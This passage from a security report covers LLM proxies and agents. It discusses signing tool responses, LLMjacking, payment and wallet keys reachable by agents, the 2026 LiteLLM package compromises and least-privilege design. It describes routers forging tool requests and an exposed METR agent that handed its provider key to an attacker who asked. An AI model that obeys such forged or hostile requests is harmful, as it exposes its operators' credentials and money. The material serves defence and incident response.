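Honest proxies often rearrange a response's fields or spacing, which would invalidate a signature over the whole response. Luo and colleagues therefore have the provider sign only the parts that determine what the agent does, such as the tool's name and arguments, after converting them to a standard form. A small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. The program has to know in advance which providers sign their responses, or an attacker could remove the signature without being detected.

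An attacker could also alter the agent's request so that the model itself writes a harmful reply and the provider signs it. To prevent this, the program next to the agent signs outgoing requests too.

In the researchers' tests, the scheme rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 unaltered ones in an agent benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to a model call that typically took almost 18 seconds. But the researchers ran the signing server themselves and did not test proxies that convert responses from one provider's format to another's, as LiteLLM does. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary text, so an attacker could still change a summary that a person reads. If a company uses its proxy to edit tool requests, perhaps to remove credit card numbers, the agent would reject the edited requests.

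The larger obstacle is that both ends have to take part. As of April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool requests, and the MCP specification had no signing feature either. Luo and colleagues wrote in May that providers attach nothing an agent could use to verify a reply.

Xie and colleagues propose a design that needs no help from providers. The part of the proxy that handles conversations runs in an enclave, an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Before sending anything, the agent's computer checks that the enclave is running the expected code. The prototype blocked all four kinds of attack the researchers tried and added about 6 milliseconds to a small request.

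The enclave would protect the conversations but not the provider keys, which stay on the ordinary part of the machine. It also passes messages along unchanged, so a company would have to give up format conversion and any guardrails that edit text on the proxy.

The simplest protection available now is to connect an agent directly to its provider. A compromised proxy then can't affect the agent, but the company can no longer limit that agent's spending centrally and has to put a provider key on the agent's machine. Direct connection makes most sense for agents that can run commands without asking for approval, since a forged reply can do the most damage through them.

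## Can a break-in reach payment systems?

Attackers who take over a proxy or an agent's machine can spend other people's money in four ways. They can run models at the owner's expense, misuse the key to a payment processor, empty a cryptocurrency wallet, or shop through an agent that has permission to buy things. Only the first is well documented in break-ins on AI systems.

| Route | What the attacker must hold | What it permits | Documented losses |
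|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | A provider key, a virtual key or a cloud role that can call models | Running models at the owner's expense | Bills of up to nearly $1 million |
| Payment processor | The merchant's key, or access to a tool that uses it | Charges, refunds, payouts and customer data, depending on the key | Stolen keys and customer records, but not from a known break-in on an AI system |
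| Cryptocurrency wallet | The wallet's private key | Sending away everything in the wallet | One theft of under $50 in a test and one of about $2,500, neither through RCE |
| Purchasing agent | The agent's signing key and, in some systems, the user's signed permission | Purchases within whatever limits others enforce | None reported in the break-ins above |

### Model use billed to the victim

Security companies call the theft of model access *LLMjacking*. A stolen provider key works without the proxy, so the proxy's budgets and rate limits don't apply to it.

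In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, was running agents on a personal cloud server (METR, 2026). The web page for controlling them was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in its AI-written code silently turned the login off. An attacker found the page, asked an agent for its provider key and got it. The attacker used that key for three weeks and also added an SSH key to get back into the server.

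In the refund example at the start, the model never received any keys. METR's agent could evidently look up its own keys, so the attacker only had to ask the agent for them.

METR values the stolen usage at about $600,000, but it didn't have to pay this because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. That helps explain why the theft went on for so long. METR also could not put a spending limit on that kind of key at the time, and its own large experiments made heavy usage and strange errors seem normal.

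A small company in Mexico did get a bill after someone stole its Google Cloud key in February 2026 and ran up $82,314.44 in charges in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company normally spent about $180 a month. It asked Google for relief but had not received any by early March. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that the developers feared insolvency even if they had to pay only a third. The charges averaged about $41,000 a day, compared with about $29,000 a day in METR's case.

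Other figures come from security companies. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April and an organization billed nearly $1 million. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, also reports nearly $1 million in charges after an accidental exposure of credentials. The descriptions of the two bills of nearly $1 million are similar enough that they may concern the same victim.

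Criminals resell much of this access. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", gray-market services that sell model use for a fraction of the official price. Many run on New API or One API, two of the proxies the agents in Amazon's report searched for. Attackers have connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes. Many providers set no limit by default and bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may not learn of the theft until the invoice arrives. Unit 42 says victims have very few ways to recover the money.

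An attacker with a privileged developer account can remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts. An ordinary provider key usually doesn't allow this, but a proxy's cloud role might if it has administrator permissions.

Some attackers run up a company's bill to cause financial damage, not to use the models. Business Standard (2026) describes a CrowdStrike report that calls this *cost harvesting* and distinguishes it from LLMjacking. A spending limit caps the loss in both cases, but an attacker who uses up the budget can also stop the company's own applications from working.

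### What a payment processor's key allows

What a thief could do with a stolen key for Stripe, which processes payments for online merchants, depends on the type of key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that an unrestricted secret key can do anything in the merchant's account. A restricted key starts with no permissions, and the merchant chooses read or write access for each type of resource.

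| Action | Unrestricted secret key | Restricted key |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Yes | Only with write permission that covers refunds |
| Create a payout | Yes, unless Stripe has limited the key | Only with write permission for payouts |
| Read customer data | Yes | Only with permission for customer records |

According to Stripe's *Why does my API key have limited access?*, a key automatically loses the ability to create payouts and transfers, or to change where payouts go, if nobody has used it for those purposes in 180 days. The key still works for charges and refunds.

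Refunds and payouts carry different risks. A refund normally goes back to the card that paid, so a thief can profit by refunding their own purchases, but refunds to strangers only cost the merchant money. An attacker who can redirect payouts may be able to send the merchant's balance to their own bank account. The help-desk agent in the earlier example doesn't need to make payouts, so its key shouldn't allow them.

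A restricted key that can issue refunds may still be able to issue many of them, so Stripe lets merchants tag a restricted key as belonging to an AI agent. By default, a person must then approve every refund, payout, outbound payment and outbound transfer that the key requests, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*. Stripe enforces this on its own servers, so an attacker can't turn the check off on the agent's machine.

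The merchant can change these rules, for instance to exempt refunds below $50 from approval. An attacker could then issue a thousand refunds of $49 each, for a total of $49,000, without approval. To prevent this, the merchant can also require approval once there are too many requests in a given period.

The default rules don't cover new charges to customers, but a merchant can add a rule for them. Reading customer data is not on the list of actions that can require approval, so the key's permissions are the main protection for customer records.

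Merchants can also restrict a key to their own servers' IP addresses. Kelly and Punjabi, who both work on security at Stripe, say in *Building security-first Stripe integrations* that this makes a stolen key useless to an attacker elsewhere. That is true of a copied key, but an attacker with RCE can send requests from the approved server. They add that restricted keys can help merchants notice a theft. A thief who doesn't know what a key can do has to try things out, and the rejected requests appear in the merchant's log. An unrestricted key produces no such warning because every request succeeds.

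### What thieves have done with payment keys

Attackers take over merchants' accounts through software flaws. Kelly and Punjabi describe a customer whose website depended on vulnerable software, which gave an attacker access to all the environment variables, including the Stripe secret key. A proxy with a payment key in its environment would be exposed in the same way, but they do not mention an AI proxy in this case or give a figure for the loss.

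A much larger theft became public on August 18, 2026, when someone posted live Stripe keys for 659 merchant accounts on a data-trading forum, along with about 35 GB of customer and payment data. Paganini's *50,000 Stripe Secrets Leaked in Public Code* (2026) reports that nobody knows where the keys came from. Likely sources include malware on developers' computers, public code and badly configured backups. According to CybersecAsia's *Live API keys expose 688,363 Stripe customer records across 42 countries* (2026), the thief apparently got the data through ordinary requests to Stripe, which an unrestricted key allows. The security company Hudson Rock counted at least 650 active secret keys in the data, according to it-daily.

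Researchers at Ransomnews also tested keys they found in public code and on exposed servers. With one active key, they got a merchant's customer list, created a fraudulent payment link and made a $1 test charge, all within 17 hours. Some merchants had replaced a leaked key but left the old one working. This is easy to do by accident because, according to Stripe's *API keys*, a merchant who replaces a key can keep the old one active for up to seven days to avoid downtime. After a break-in, the merchant should make the old key expire immediately.

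Microsoft, Sysdig and METR have described break-ins on proxies or agent frameworks, and Darktrace found a proxy hijacking. None of these is known to have led to a theft through a payment processor. One reason may be that a proxy that only forwards requests to models doesn't need a payment key. Such thefts may also have happened without anyone tracing them to an AI system. When a thief uses a valid key, the processor's log doesn't show where the key came from, and the origin of the 659 merchants' keys is still unknown.

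The merchant would probably bear the loss. In a notice updated on August 14, Stripe (2026) tells account holders that they are responsible for losses from a stolen key. This includes losses on connected accounts, which belong to other businesses that take payments through the merchant's platform.

### Tokens instead of card numbers

Most merchants' servers never need to handle card numbers. When a customer types one into the payment page, code from Stripe can send it straight from the browser to Stripe, which returns a *token* that stands in for the card. The merchant's server receives only the token. The browser makes this request with a publishable key, which can create tokens but cannot charge a card or read the merchant's data.

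An attacker who breaks into the server therefore finds no card numbers to use in other shops. But the merchant can charge a returning customer by sending Stripe the saved token and the merchant's key, and an attacker who has both can do the same. The charge goes into the merchant's balance, so the attacker needs further access, such as control over payouts, to collect the money.

The merchant can lose money even if the attacker collects nothing. Recoleta, a site that summarizes articles, describes a start-up whose founder had put the secret key in the website's public code. Someone copied it and charged 175 customers $500 each. The founder reported losing $2,500 in Stripe fees, which is roughly the cost of processing $87,500 in charges, so the founder presumably refunded the customers but could not get the fees back. The account is second-hand, and the attacker used a leaked key rather than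 RCE.

Whether a proxy handles card numbers also affects which rules it has to meet. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, covers systems that store, process or transmit card data. It also covers systems that have unrestricted connections to those systems or could affect the security of card data.

A proxy may well be outside the standard if its agent looks up refunds by order number, the agent's payment tool uses only tokens, and the proxy is on a separate network from any card data. If customers start typing their card numbers into the help-desk chat, the proxy transmits those numbers to the model provider and falls within the standard. A guardrail that removes card numbers does not change this, because the proxy has to receive a number before it can remove it. A proxy that never receives card numbers can also be covered if it could affect their security, for example if an attacker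 on the proxy could make a coding agent alter the payment page where customers enter them.

### Wallet keys

A cryptocurrency wallet has a private key, and anyone who holds it can sign a transfer of everything in the wallet. Usually no processor has to approve the transfer and no bank can reverse it. An agent that pays with cryptocurrency may need such a key on its machine.

The researchers who tested 428 routers planted the private key to a wallet to see whether a router would steal from the wallet. They opened an account with each router and ran a sandboxed coding agent through it, giving the agent realistic tasks such as installing packages. The traffic exposed their own credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and the key to the wallet, which held less than $50 of Ethereum. Crosley gives the results separately for paid and free routers.

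| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool request | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

None of the 28 paid routers was seen using a stolen Amazon key, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than the free ones. If paid routers used stolen keys as often as free ones did (4.25%), there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no cases among 28.

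The counts are probably too low, because the researchers counted an Amazon key as stolen only when someone later used it. They would have missed a router that saved a key without using it. A thief may also prefer to wait for a wallet with more than $50 in it. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study does show that some people who can read an agent's traffic, as an attacker on a company's proxy can, will spend what they find in it.

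*Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a larger loss that involved no break-in. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for code to trade cryptocurrency. The code it wrote sent the user's private key to a malicious website, and the user lost the wallet's entire balance, about $2,500, within 30 minutes of running it. An attacker with RCE on a machine that holds a wallet key could empty the wallet just as quickly.

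### Agents with permission to buy things

Several payment systems limit what an agent can buy on a user's behalf. An attacker with RCE on the agent's host can ignore any limit enforced only by the agent's own software, but not one that a merchant or payment company checks.

x402 is an open standard that lets programs pay for things on the web, usually with cryptocurrency. A website answers a request with its price, as x402's documentation shows, along with the address to pay and a time limit. The agent then signs a payment. In the most common form, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount, the period in which the payment is valid and a number that prevents reuse, according to Fireblocks, a company that stores cryptocurrency for businesses. In an example from PayAI, the payment is valid for 65 seconds.

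These limits stop someone who intercepts a signed payment from raising the amount, redirecting the money or using the payment twice. But if the signing key is on the agent's host, an attacker with RCE can sign new, valid payments to themselves until the wallet is empty. An operator can reduce the loss by keeping little money in the wallet, or by moving the signing key to a separate service that enforces its own limits.

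Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay replace the card number with a token meant for a particular agent. An attacker on the agent's host wouldn't get the card number but might be able to spend with the token, up to any limits the card network or bank enforces.

AP2, a protocol that Google launched, ties the agent's authority to the user's signed approval. According to Eco, it gives merchants and payment companies proof that a person approved a purchase, but does not move money itself. Eco dates the latest version, 0.2.0, to April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using it.

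If the user is present, the agent prepares a purchase, and the user sees the final details before signing on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model. An attacker on the agent's host can propose a fraudulent purchase but still needs the user's signature. This protection is strongest when the screen is on a different device. If it is on the machine the attacker controls, the attacker might show the user one purchase and get a signature for another.

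If the user is absent, the agent acts under permission the user signed in advance. Suppose this permission lets the agent buy running shoes from one store for up to $120 and expires on Friday. When the agent finds a pair, it signs the specific purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

An attacker with RCE could also sign with the agent's key. They couldn't buy a laptop or pay a different store, because the other parties would reject the purchase. They could still buy shoes for $120, and might have them sent elsewhere if the user's conditions don't specify a delivery address.

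The attacker might also buy several pairs. AP2 does not allow an agent to reuse a permission unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule applies to the agent's software, which the attacker now controls. Preventing a second purchase therefore depends on someone else noticing that the permission has already been used for one. AP2 recommends making each permission expire as soon as the task allows, which gives an attacker less time.

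AP2's signed records are also meant to serve as evidence in payment disputes. After a break-in, they could hurt the user's case, because the fraudulent purchase would have a valid signature from the agent's key and would meet the conditions the user had signed. The records alone would not distinguish it from a purchase the user wanted.

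## How far did the 2026 LiteLLM package compromises spread?

Attackers can compromise many LLM proxies at once by altering the software before companies install it. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most people install Python software. Both attacks began with credentials that their owners knew were exposed but had not fully replaced.

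### October: from an old key to a malicious release

In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace the October attack to a settings file that LiteLLM accidentally published in a public GitHub repository on May 27. The file contained a master key for the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running agents that propose code changes.

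LiteLLM soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting the file did not remove copies people had already made. Jensen and Wang's account links to the old version.

An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days after the leak. The AI agents in Amazon's report would have dismissed a key that old as low-value.

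The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could submit their changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave the same access the owner had, so the attacker could change every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when they use a token from its command-line tool, because they already passed two-factor authentication to get it.

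That evening the attacker added code to temporary branches of two repositories. LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and packages new code, ran it. The code collected the secrets available to the build system, including similar GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers. The attacker also got tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for provider keys.

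With three people's GitHub tokens, the attacker could propose a change as one person and approve it as another. But LiteLLM had moved its release process to a separate repository after the March attack, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's first incident report. Approvals there were tightly restricted, and the attacker failed to get a change accepted. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn the restrictions off.

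The one remaining safeguard was that a release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though that would have left another conspicuous entry in the log.

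Most of the times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Time (UTC) on October 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes Docker images containing the same version |
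| 11:53 to 11:54 | Someone deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon credentials |

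The malicious version was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. The Docker images were available for longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry.

LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. The signature is evidence of which pipeline produced the software, but it offers no protection if an attacker controls the code that goes into that pipeline. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and by November 15 had started signing releases without a stored key. This change leaves no long-lived key to steal, but by itself it wouldn't have prevented the October attack.

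### Code that runs whenever Python starts

A Python package's code normally runs only when a program imports it. But Python can also run code at startup, before the user's program. It reads every `.pth` file in its package folder. These files usually list other folders to search for packages, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. It also runs a file named `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one, which companies can use to apply their own settings to every program.

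The October release, LiteLLM 1.107.0, contained a credential stealer in a `.pth` file and a separate backdoor in `sitecustomize.py`, according to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026). Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also covers code that the malware could load from elsewhere.

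Suppose a server runs LiteLLM and a nightly backup script from the same Python installation. The script never uses LiteLLM, but when it starts, Python runs the malware first, with the script's privileges and environment variables. If those variables include a password for the company's backup storage, the malware can read it, even though the proxy never had that password. A script with its own Python installation would not start the malware, but malware that was already running could still read any of the script's files that the malware's account had permission to read.

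Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the October malware took environment variables, SSH keys, credentials for the major cloud companies, build-system secrets, tokens for AI coding tools and passwords saved in browsers. On cloud machines, it also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* confirms that it took the provider keys stored by the proxy.

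A company can have LiteLLM without knowing it, because installing one package can automatically install others that it depends on. In March, one developer who had never chosen to install LiteLLM got a malicious version through a plug-in for a coding tool. Companies therefore have to search their machines for the package itself, since asking teams whether they use a LiteLLM proxy would miss cases like this one.

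### March: a security scanner in the build process

The March attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua disclosed a breach on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once. Trend Micro quotes Aqua's later admission that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens". On March 19, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also altered nearly all existing versions of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system.

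LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own build process, so the altered scanner could read LiteLLM's build secrets, including a token for publishing packages on PyPI. On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without going through LiteLLM's release process. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that both versions contained malware that ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy code. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file that made the malware run whenever Python started.

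Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. Both start at 10:39 UTC, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the quarantine at about 13:38, roughly three hours later, while The Hacker News (2026), in an August review, gives LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes. LiteLLM still tells users to treat any installation that day between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as suspect. Operators should check that full window, since reviewing a few extra hours of records takes little effort compared with the harm of missing an infected machine.

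An audit led by the security company Mandiant compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with LiteLLM's source code and found no other compromised releases. LiteLLM then resumed publishing on March 31 (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

Stopping the two attacks required different defenses. In March, someone with the publishing token could bypass LiteLLM's release process. By October, the company had strengthened that process, but someone with the owner's GitHub token could take it over. LiteLLM acknowledges in *What we are changing after October 21* that its improvements after March did not prevent the second attack.

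### Downloads, stolen files and victims

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October release, or about 470 a minute, which suggests that automated systems accounted for most of them. Download counts can overstate the number of victims. A company whose build system reinstalled its packages 200 times that morning could add 200 downloads while exposing a single set of credentials. Security companies also download new packages to inspect them, and some machines that installed the release may have had no way to send data out.

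The figure could also be too low. A company may download a package once and then install its saved copy on hundreds of machines, and the count may leave out the Docker images. But companies that had pinned an older version were safe unless something upgraded it, and LiteLLM says customers using its private enterprise release were not affected.

The attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the October upload, which is the best evidence that the release caused harm. Martin reports that the attacker checked which AI models the accounts could use, a step Wiz considers typical of LLMjacking. As of October 26, five days after the release, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach, though some may not have known of one yet or may have chosen not to disclose it.

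Much more is public about March because security companies later obtained files that the attackers had stolen. In August the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK linked roughly 434,000 files to more than 2,500 organizations. Hudson Rock, another security company, examined 433,909 files. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, Hudson Rock tied 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 company domains, an average of about 48 per domain.

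It can be hard to identify who owns a file. One set of data contained a SiriusXM email address, but the server names showed that the build machine belonged to AdsWizz, a subsidiary. CloudSEK gives its highest confidence rating only when an organization's own domain appears in the data. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owners, so nobody can warn them.

These figures measure exposure better than a download count does, because the attackers took the files. The figures don't show whether anyone used the credentials, so a company on CloudSEK's list may not have had a further break-in. TeamPCP's campaign also included the altered Trivy scanner, so some of the files may have come from Trivy instead of LiteLLM.

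Only a few organizations have confirmed damage from the wider campaign, and most of those cases came through Trivy.

| Organization | Confirmed effect | Source of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, an AI recruiting company | A breach, which it says it contained | Malicious LiteLLM versions |
| Checkmarx, a software security company | Access to its GitHub repositories and publication of malicious software | Trivy |
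| European Commission | Compromise of an Amazon cloud account and theft of about 91.7 GB of compressed data | Trivy, according to the EU's cybersecurity service |
| ownCloud, which makes file-sharing software | Effects on its build systems, with no compromise of customer data | Trivy |

On March 31, Mercor became the first organization to confirm that it was a victim of the campaign. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB of data, including source code, a user database, recorded interviews and images of passports. Mercor confirmed the breach, but the size and contents of the theft are the group's own claims. Hartman writes that the attackers reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. If so, the damage came from a credential that gave access to systems well beyond any AI model.

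Mercor also called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. CloudSEK's later figures make it plausible that thousands of companies were exposed, but there is no public evidence of thousands of break-ins like Mercor's.

### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

The attacker had started testing Amazon credentials no later than three hours after PyPI quarantined the October release. Removing a malicious package from PyPI prevents new infections, and removing it from a machine stops further theft, but neither step invalidates passwords the attacker already has.

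Uninstalling the package may not remove all the malware. The Korean summary tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2. One likely reason is that pip, the standard installer, is a Python program, so running it can start the malware. The March malware also installed a backdoor as a system service. InfoStealers advises looking for unexpected `.pth` files and services with misleading names, such as "System Telemetry Service".

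The malware collected whatever it could find, so LiteLLM advises anyone who installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to replace every credential that computer could reach. LiteLLM also revoked every token for its own internal systems and suppliers, including tokens it had no evidence the attacker had reached.

Investigating first and replacing only the credentials that logs show someone used causes less disruption, but it gives the attacker time. After the March attack, TeamPCP used TruffleHog to check which stolen credentials still worked. Hartman's report cites Wiz's findings that the group was listing the machines, databases and storage in victims' Amazon accounts within 24 hours of confirming the credentials. Attackers can also wait, and the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the original theft.

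For some credentials, replacement is only part of the work. The table applies to a typical LiteLLM proxy.

| Credential | How to stop the old one from working | What the owner still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key | Delete it in the provider's account | Unexpected charges |
| Database password | Change it and end open connections | Records the attacker copied or changed |
| Master key and virtual keys | Replace them on the proxy | Administrator accounts and keys that the attacker created |
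| Cloud role | Block the temporary credentials it has already issued | New machines, accounts or permissions in the cloud |
| SSH key | Remove its public half from every machine that accepts it | Keys that the attacker added |
| GitHub or publishing token | Revoke it | Changes to code, build settings and published software |

Checking publishing tokens matters most for others who use the company's software. In March, attackers used a stolen publishing token to spread their attack from Trivy to LiteLLM, and then to LiteLLM's users. If any of those users also published software, the attackers could have stolen their publishing tokens and compromised their packages too.

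### A working order for the clean-up

The order of the work affects whether it succeeds:

1. Isolate the machine. Cut off its network access, including its access to the cloud metadata service, but keep its disk and logs for investigators. Pause any build jobs that could install the malicious version again.
2. Revoke the old credentials, using a computer that never ran the malicious package. Start with those that can create or read other credentials, such as a GitHub owner's token or access to a secret manager.
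3. Rebuild the machine from a clean image and a version of LiteLLM known to be safe. Don't copy the old Python installation across.
4. Issue new credentials to the rebuilt machine only, and test that the old ones no longer work.

If the owner issues new credentials before rebuilding a compromised machine, malware on it can steal those too. The attackers hid code on the RAGFlow server for this purpose. If the owner revokes credentials one at a time, an attacker may be able to use one that still works to read the replacements. Aqua's description of its own failed clean-up fits this pattern.

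LiteLLM avoided this in October by removing every account from its GitHub organization at once, except one that it was confident the attacker had not affected. It then worked out how to restore access safely. It also locked its public registries so that nobody could publish another release.

The drawback is that applications that depend on the proxy can't call models from the first step, when the machine loses network access, until the fourth. A company can shorten this outage by building the clean machine in advance, without any credentials, and switching to it as soon as it has revoked the old credentials. It shouldn't keep the old keys active to avoid the outage. Short-lived credentials reduce the work, but the attacker may have used them to create something that lasts longer.

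After replacing stolen credentials, it is easy to skip testing the old ones because the new ones already work. In August, nearly five months after the March attack, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys were still valid. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the organization that owned them insisted it had already replaced them. It may have created new keys without disabling the old ones, as some of the Stripe merchants did. An owner can check whether the old keys still work by trying each one.

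## How does least-privilege design limit what an attacker can reach?

Least-privilege design removes unneeded access before a break-in, so an attacker finds less to steal, whereas replacing stolen credentials limits the harm afterward. A proxy still needs some access to function, so an attacker with remote code execution (RCE) on it can do whatever it ordinarily does, including calling models and reading conversations.

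### A private interface for administrators

LiteLLM handles model requests and administrative commands on the same server, although applications in many places need to send model requests and only a few people need to administer the proxy. An operator can put a web server in front of the proxy to open the model endpoints to everyone and restrict the rest to a private network. Outsiders and ordinary users then can't reach the endpoints for configuration, guardrails and user records, where several of LiteLLM's worst flaws were. A list of permitted endpoints is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which goes out of date whenever a new version adds a feature.

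If agents use the proxy's MCP endpoint, that endpoint has to stay open, so this measure would not have stopped the MCP login bypass. One program still holds all the secrets, so an attacker who gets RCE through any open endpoint can read them.

A more thorough design runs two programs: one on a private network that lets administrators change keys and settings, and another that serves applications and can only read them. An attacker with RCE on the second program can steal the provider keys it uses, but can't write a new administrator account into the database. The company has to maintain both programs, and people who create their own virtual keys must connect to the private network.

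### Submitted code in a separate process

LiteLLM's guardrail test relied on searching for forbidden terms, and a longer list would not have made it safe. A Python program can assemble a function's name from pieces or reach the function through another object that refers to it. Filtering this way requires predicting from the text what a program will do, and an attacker can keep rewriting the program until one version passes.

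Running the program in a separate process moves the check to when the program acts. To open a file or connect to a network, the program must go through the operating system, which checks the process's permissions regardless of how the code is written. If the process has no secrets in its environment, no network connection and no access to the proxy's files, a malicious guardrail running in it has no provider key to steal.

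The attacker can still make the guardrail approve requests that it should block, or try to escape the sandbox through a flaw in the operating system. A small virtual machine, like the one Langflow offers for some code, is harder to escape because it has its own operating system. Sandboxes take time to start, or use memory if they are kept ready. A sandboxed guardrail that looks something up on another server won't work until the operator allows that connection.

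### Several proxies instead of one

A company can give each team, or each kind of data, its own proxy. An attacker who takes over a proxy shared by fifty teams gets all fifty teams' provider keys, but if the teams are split evenly across five proxies, taking over one exposes only ten teams' keys. This works only if the proxies have different provider keys, databases and salt keys. If all five use the same provider account, an attacker can reach that account by compromising any one of them.

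Splitting one proxy that holds 50 teams' keys into five that hold 10 each may not reduce the expected damage. If each proxy has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, the single proxy loses 0.02 × 50 = 1 team's keys a year on average, and the five smaller ones together lose 5 × 0.02 × 10 = 1. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 2% to 9.6%, while the chance of losing all 50 teams' keys at once falls almost to zero. But break-ins usually aren't independent, because five copies of the same version have the same flaws.

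Splitting is more useful when it lets the company protect one proxy better than the others. Say ten of the teams handle customer data, and their proxy sits on a private network with MCP and guardrails turned off. If that cuts its chance of a break-in to 0.5%, the expected loss for those teams drops from 0.2 to 0.05. Teams that want the extra features can use another proxy that doesn't carry customer data. The company then has more updates to install and spending reports to combine.

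### Why a container may hold back so little

Most of what an attacker wants from an LLM proxy is inside its container or reachable over the network, so an attacker with broad network access can use it without escaping the container.

Running as root, as the commands in Wiz's guardrail demonstration did, lets an attacker read every file in the container and change the installed program. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and by default the kernel treats root in a container as root on the host with some powers removed. A kernel flaw or a carelessly shared folder can give the attacker those powers too.

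The table lists measures that make the container more of an obstacle.

| Measure | What an attacker with RCE loses | What the attacker keeps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged service account | Power to change the installed program or the machine's settings | Every secret the proxy itself can read | Features that save files need a folder of their own |
| Narrow database role | Other data on the same database server | Records the proxy must read | Upgrades that change tables need a second account |
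| No Docker socket | Other containers' secrets and an easy route to the host | The container's own secrets | Workflow tools need another way to start containers |
| No access to the metadata service | The machine's cloud role | Any cloud keys stored in the container | The proxy can't use that role to call models |
| Egress control | Most ways to download tools and send data out | Permitted addresses, and replies to incoming requests | Each new provider or tool needs a rule |

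An unprivileged service account takes little effort to set up and blocks many of the ways an attacker could persist on the machine, but it doesn't protect the provider keys. The proxy has to read them, so an attacker who takes over its account can read them too.

Database roles limit which tables an account can read or change. A *view* can limit access further, to chosen rows and columns. The help-desk agent from the refund example could use a view that shows only the order number, amount and delivery status of orders from the past 90 days. If the company has five years of orders at a steady rate, the view exposes about 5% of them, and no addresses. A person then has to handle complaints about older orders. These limits also apply to an attacker who uses SQL injection, because the database checks the role however the query arrives.

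The role for LiteLLM's own database is harder to narrow because the proxy looks up virtual keys there. A database function that accepts one key and returns only that key's record would stop an attacker from copying the whole table, but LiteLLM's code would have to change to use it.

Operators sometimes mount the Docker socket read-only to limit the risk. This protects the socket file but doesn't restrict the commands a program can send through it. A safer arrangement is a small separate service that accepts only requests to start approved containers with fixed settings. An attacker could still start those containers, perhaps many of them.

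If the proxy needs cloud credentials, platforms such as Kubernetes can give it its own identity instead of the machine's. An attacker who compromises the proxy can then use only that identity's permissions.

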